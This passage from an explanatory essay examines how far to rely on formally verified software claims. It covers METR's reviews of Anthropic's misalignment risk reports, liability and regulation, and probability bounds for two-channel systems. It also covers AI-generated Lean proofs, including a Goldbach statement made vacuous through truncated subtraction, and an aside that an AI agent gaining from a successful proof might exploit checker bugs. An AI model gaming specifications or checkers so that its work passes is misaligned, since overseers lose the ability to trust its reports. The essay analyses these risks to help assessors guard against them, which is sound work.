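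Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected without examining a riskier AI model that runs inside the company with fewer controls. They therefore want every report to list its assumptions, and its conclusions to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

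### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its latest *Risk Report* (2026). One section is close to an assurance case. It sets out numbered claims, including "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", to support the conclusion that Anthropic's AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

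METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, received the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In October, it gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

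If the risk is low because the AI models are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model. A reader of the public report who credits the safeguards instead might still rely on that conclusion.

The review is limited too, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and could not check whether it was accurate or complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

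METR had much wider access for its next review, but the public could see less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what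 was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that regulators and certifiers should not rely on METR as a check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its reviews are worthless. METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

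Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic obstacle is that AI companies do not yet make structured claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. "The risk is low" leaves far more to judgement than "the parser never writes outside its block". Even a very independent auditor would have to decide what evidence would count against the first claim.

### When the proof was valid but beside the point

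Suppose the supplier's library reports a heart rate of 180 as 80, the monitor sounds no alarm, and a patient dies. The proof of memory safety is still valid, but the device company had relied on it as evidence that the measurements were right, which the proof never covered.

The patient's family would probably start with the device company. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and does not require injured people to prove negligence. The company would be liable if the monitor was defective, and the supplier could be liable too if its library caused the defect. A theorem about memory would not help either of them, because it is unrelated to the error.

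The two companies might then sue each other over the cost, and the outcome would depend mainly on their contract and on what the supplier had told its customer. The supplier would have a strong defence if its claim sheet listed "correct results" under "Left out", but a much weaker one if its brochure promised a "formally verified parser" for medical readings. The device company can reduce the uncertainty by stating in the contract which decisions it will base on the theorem and asking the supplier to confirm that the theorem is suitable for those decisions.

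An auditor's liability depends on the purpose of the statement. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court ruled that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had used the accounts to plan a takeover, because the audit was not done for that purpose. An auditor who signed a statement about memory safety could make a similar argument. The rule differs in other countries, so the statement should name its intended recipient and use.

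Holding a certifier responsible can be just as hard. After the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, patients sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits, though it must act on evidence that they may be unsafe. Whether the certifier owes patients compensation depends on national law.

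### Why an authority may refuse a proof

An official can run a proof checker without being an expert in formal methods. Somebody must also judge the specification and the processor model, which is harder, and few regulators employ anyone who could do it. If the official accepts the proof in place of tests and the product later fails, the authority will have to explain a decision it did not understand. Asking for the usual tests is safer for the official, even if the proof is better evidence.

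An authority can reasonably refuse a proof if nobody available to it can judge the specification. The refusal is harder to defend if the authority never looks for outside help, because producers then pay for both the proof and the tests, and many will drop the proof. Rules alone do not solve this problem. NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that NASA expected authorities and applicants to need further guidance even after DO-333 appeared. NASA therefore paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through examples for both groups.

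Applicants can also make acceptance easier. Airbus discussed its method with the authorities while the older standard was still in force, and got their agreement to use proof instead of unit tests. The device company could do the same before its supplier starts work. It could also show the regulator a deliberately broken version of the library that fails verification, and offer to pay for an expert the regulator chooses.

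### Shared public checkers

A public body could do part of this work once for everyone by running several independent proof checkers and maintaining approved processor models and standard specifications for common properties, such as memory safety. A producer would submit its proof and receive a signed result that any authority could accept. Small countries would not need their own specialists for every proof language, and applicants would not each have to qualify the same tool. NIST already runs a comparable service for cryptography, in which its server sends test inputs to a product and automatically checks the answers.

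A shared service could also respond faster to bugs. Under DO-330, a qualification applies to a particular version of a tool. When Lean's developers fixed the soundness bug of August 2026, a manufacturer with a qualified copy would have had to choose between the qualified version, which still had the bug, and the corrected version, which was not yet qualified. A public body could qualify the corrected version once and rerun every stored proof.

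But if everyone relied on the same service, its mistakes would affect everyone, and attackers would have a strong reason to look for them. The body would need money for large proofs, a way to decide which languages to support, and a law settling its liability for a wrong result. Its staff would also have to resist pressure to add a convenient specification that proved very little. Even a good standard specification would cover only general properties, and somebody would still have to judge whether the device company's requirements were right for patients.

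The message library's supplier would not want to upload its proof to a government server. An accredited auditor could instead run the public checkers at the supplier's offices and sign the result. The regulator would then also have to trust the auditor, but it would not have to trust a checker that the supplier had chosen.

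## Deciding how far to rely on a claim

By now the device company has a claim sheet for the supplier's message library, matching hashes, an auditor's attestation and a list of discharged assumptions. Any of these could be wrong, and the company has to decide whether to put the library into monitors that hospitals may use for ten years. A rough calculation shows where most of its doubt comes from.

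### Adding up the doubt

The claim that the library is memory-safe in the monitor can be false only if at least one of the four links has failed. Suppose the company's engineers agree on these illustrative figures:

| Link | What a failure would mean | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem does not state what the company needs | 5% |
| Model | The real processor or operating system behaves differently | 2% |
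| Binary | The monitors run a different file | 1% |
| Proof | The checkers accepted a false proof | 0.1% |

The chance that the claim fails is at most the sum of these figures, 8.1%. In 1,000 purchases like this one, the specification would be wrong in 50, the model in 20, the binary in 10 and the proof in one. If no purchase has more than one fault, 81 are affected. If some have several, fewer are affected, though never fewer than 50. The 8.1% limit holds whether or not the faults are independent; if they are, the chance is 7.9%. The chance of an actual memory error is probably lower, because a library can be safe even when the argument for its safety has a gap.

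The company can now compare ways of spending its money:

| Improvement | Effect on the link | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Add a better proof checker | 0.1% to 0.01% | 8.01% |
| Compare hashes automatically on every monitor | 1% to 0.1% | 7.2% |
| Pay an independent expert to review the specification | 5% to 2% | 5.1% |

If a false claim would lead to a recall costing $10 million, the specification review is worth up to $300,000 and the better checker up to $9,000.

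The 0.1% is reasonable for an honest producer and up-to-date checkers. If the producer is an AI agent that gains from a successful proof, the kernel bugs of 2026 would justify a higher figure, and a second checker would be worth more. The sum also leaves out any link nobody thought to list, so the engineers should add an entry for the unexpected.

### When one channel may be perfect

A product with a backup can be safer than any single claim about it implies. In the early 1990s, Littlewood became involved in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor alone. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

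Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much credit such a pair deserves. They call the complex channel A and the simple one B:

```
chance that the system fails on a demand  <=  pA * pB

pA:  chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand
pB:  chance that B is imperfect (would fail on at least one demand)
```

The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about its whole design, so knowing it doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a particular demand. An assessor can therefore multiply the chance that A fails by the chance that B is imperfect.

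Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels is not valid, because both channels may fail on the same demands, just as two sepsis networks trained at one hospital may miss the same patients. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will usually fail more often than once in a million.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share almost no machinery.
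- A "perfect" channel never breaks the critical safety requirements. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
- The estimate of pA comes from demands like those in real use. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000.
- The assessors allow separately for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement.

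For the last condition they add a term C, the chance of such a common cause, so the bound becomes C + PA × PB. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C. The capital letters mark the assessors' estimates, since nobody knows the true values.

Suppose the device company's main alarm software misses one dangerous heart rate in 1,000. The company adds a small verified program that sounds a buzzer whenever the heart rate leaves fixed limits, and puts the chance that this program is imperfect at 8.1%, using the same four figures as before:

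```
C + PA * PB  =  0.00001 + 0.001 * 0.081  =  0.000091
```

The monitor would miss at most about one dangerous heart rate in 11,000, even though the company has real doubts about the buzzer's proof. But if both channels get their readings through the message library, both will miss a heart rate of 180 that the library reports as 80. If this happened once in 2,000 demands, C would be 0.0005 and the bound would rise to about one in 1,700. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled sensor data and had no diverse backup.

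A second channel also adds false alarms, and nurses may learn to ignore a buzzer that often sounds for no reason. The formula covers only one demand at a time. Over the monitor's life, the chance of at least one miss could still approach 8.1%, because an imperfect buzzer may eventually face a demand on which both channels fail.

### Where a number for perfection comes from

Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting a program's chance of perfection by imagining all the programs that its development process might have produced for the same problem. The chance of perfection is the share of those programs without a fault. This gives the term a meaning even for a program that already exists, which either has a fault or does not.

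An assessor starts with an estimate based on the process and revises it as evidence comes in. Good evidence would include a short specification that experts have compared with the safety requirements, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. If even one test fails, the argument no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole channel then needs replacing.

A track record would also help. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Under a simple textbook rule, if 48 comparable alarms had all proved perfect and the assessor began with no opinion either way, the chance that the next one is imperfect would be 1 in 50, or 2%. In practice, years of service without a failure are only evidence of perfection, and few suppliers have 48 comparable products. Most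 of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in unverified code around the proofs, so an assessor should assign a much higher chance of perfection to a small isolated program than to a whole product.

One objection is that all these numbers are guesses. Littlewood and Rushby largely accept this, describing their figures as representations of the assessors' beliefs. The guesses also depend on one another. An assessor who sees channel A fail a test may begin to doubt that the developers understood the requirements for channel B. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* treats this dependence as a problem the original formula leaves open. British assessors often refuse to credit any system with a chance of failure below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks.

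Guesses are good enough for choosing what to check next. If the chance of a wrong specification were 2% or 15% instead of 5%, it would still be far larger than the 0.1% for the proof, so the review would remain the better purchase. Guesses are much less suitable for supporting a claim such as "the monitor fails once in 11,000 demands". A company that shows this figure to a regulator should also show how it changes when PB or C is ten times larger.

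### Proofs without readers

Some critics have doubted that a long formal proof should change anyone's estimate at all. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that even in mathematics a proof does not create belief by itself. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who look for mistakes. If it survives, other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Each step could expose an error, so the theorem becomes more believable with each one it passes.

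Two examples show how unreliable a single proof can be. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group obtained contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then reached the American result by a different method.

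De Millo and colleagues thought program verifications could never go through this process because they were too long and too dull for anyone to read, discuss or reuse. In their view, a recipient "either believes them blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also objected that real programs change constantly and have very complicated specifications. The argument remains controversial. The title of Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) comes from a complaint that their paper was included in a book of classic works in computer science.

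One reply is that a machine is better than a reader at checking individual steps. A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's argument, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, gives a more recent example from the 722 papers of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had come with Lean code.

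Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving is a social activity but deny that formal verification conflicts with it. They want verification tools to make collaboration easier. Mathlib is a good example because many people read, generalise and reuse its definitions. A theorem stated using them benefits from this social process even if nobody reads its proof.

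The prediction that long machine proofs would have no readers has come true with AI. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of about 43.1 million lines that AI agents produced in 24 days. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which filled roughly 15,000 pages.

Xena's post shows that few people now read even the statement of a formally proved theorem. Understanding what Axiom proved requires around 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them outside Mathlib, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct, since a mistake in them would often have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code,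 about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed so.

A successful proof is no evidence for a definition that makes the theorem too easy. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick, in outline, was to replace an equation with a subtraction:

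```
intended:   p + q = n
submitted:  (p + q) - n = 0
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second line for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof kernels accepted the theorem, and checking it with another would not have revealed this problem.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to conclude that verification could not affect anyone's confidence, because recipients can now have a machine check the steps. They also observed that mathematicians pay attention to simple, attractive statements and ignore those full of conditions and exceptions, and this still applies to the specification. The Riemann hypothesis is simple and attractive, so experts had examined it long before Alpöge's proof. A specification for a parser of medical messages is full of conditions and exceptions, so nobody will examine it out of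 interest and the device company has to pay someone to do so.

### A new attack on post-quantum cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of machine-checked results about lattices, the regular grids of points on which several post-quantum cryptographic systems are based. The most important paper describes a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems related to two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had been growing for two weeks, including false claims that the older RSA system had been broken.

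Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with several members of a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The panel's first report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared on the same day as the papers. It gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks is fixed. The exponent is at most some constant c times log n, but the formula does not give c. ML-KEM uses blocks of size 256, for which the formula comes to 2^(64c) if the logarithm is to base 2. The theorem is consistent with c being 1, which would mean 2^64 operations, a worrying number, and also with c being 20, which would mean 2^1280, more than any computer could ever perform.

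The panel therefore had to estimate how many operations the attack would actually take, and used AI models to help optimise it. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of either standard. CIRG also pointed out that the theorem describes what happens as the blocks get larger, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more blocks of the same size. Still, CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would threaten the standards.

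The experts' resulting advice depended on what an organisation was already using. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations that already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change was the greater danger. CIRG advised everyone else to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. On December 3, NIST (2026) confirmed that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move. An organisation that had read only "AI finds attack on post-quantum standards" might have postponed the move, leaving its data under weaker protection.

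CIRG also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and designing products so that one system can be replaced quickly. This advice is sensible whether or not the attack improves. The same reasoning applies to the cryptographic discoveries that US agencies announced on December 2 without giving details. Matishak and Martin report that the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. The operators could not check the discoveries, but they already had good reasons to replace old encryption.

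### Is it really Yang–Mills theory?

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory raised the more basic problem of whether its Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI said that its AI had proved that the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object. It brought the result to a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking the definitions.

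The Lean proof was valid, but Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that a proof checker cannot detect.

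The device company could copy this method. Its engineers could write a few properties that any correct message parser must have, without showing them to the supplier in advance, and then ask for proofs. If the supplier's specification is too weak, at least one proof will probably fail.

The committee's work also delayed access for everyone else. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to publish the material, which included 1,147 pages besides the Lean version. Until publication, outsiders had to trust five people. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, but decided that the physics community should set any such policy. They released the remaining material at once, marking each item as unassessed and listing any known problems beside it. A supplier could do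 the same with a proof that its auditor has not finished checking.

### A decision procedure

The device company can use the following steps for the message library, and a regulator or another customer could use them for a different claim:

1. **Write down the decision.** "Is the library verified?" is too vague. "Shall we install version 2.1 in 5,000 monitors in March?" has consequences that the company can estimate.
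2. **Estimate the cost of acting wrongly.** Include harm to patients as well as money, and ask how quickly the company could undo the decision. It can replace a library by a software update, but it cannot take back a leaked patient record.
3. **Estimate the cost of not acting.** If the company rejects the library, the hospitals may keep an older parser with no proof and more bugs. A delay of six months may also mean six months without earlier warnings of sepsis.
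4. **List the links and check the weakest one first.** Stop when the next check would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent.
5. **Match the checking to the stakes.** The table below gives a starting point.
6. **Decide, and record what would change the decision.** A counterexample, a new processor or an expired attestation should reopen the question.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
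| **Minor harm** | Read the claim sheet and compare the hashes | Also recheck the proof or get an auditor's attestation |
| **Serious harm** | Also have an expert review the specification, then start with a small trial | Also use independent checkers, test on the real hardware and add a backup that does not depend on the claim |

A formula helps with steps 2 and 3. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from relying on a false claim, and D the loss from rejecting a true one. Relying on the claim has the lower expected loss if p × L is less than (1 − p) × D. When p is 8.1%, this holds as long as L is less than about 11 times D. After the specification review, p is 5.1% and the limit rises to about 19 times D.

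If the company thinks a memory error in all 5,000 monitors would be 50 times as bad as a delay, it should not install the library everywhere in March, even after the review. It could start with 100 monitors in one hospital, where nurses continue their usual rounds and engineers can restore the old software within an hour. This makes L much smaller, and the other hospitals wait only until the trial ends.
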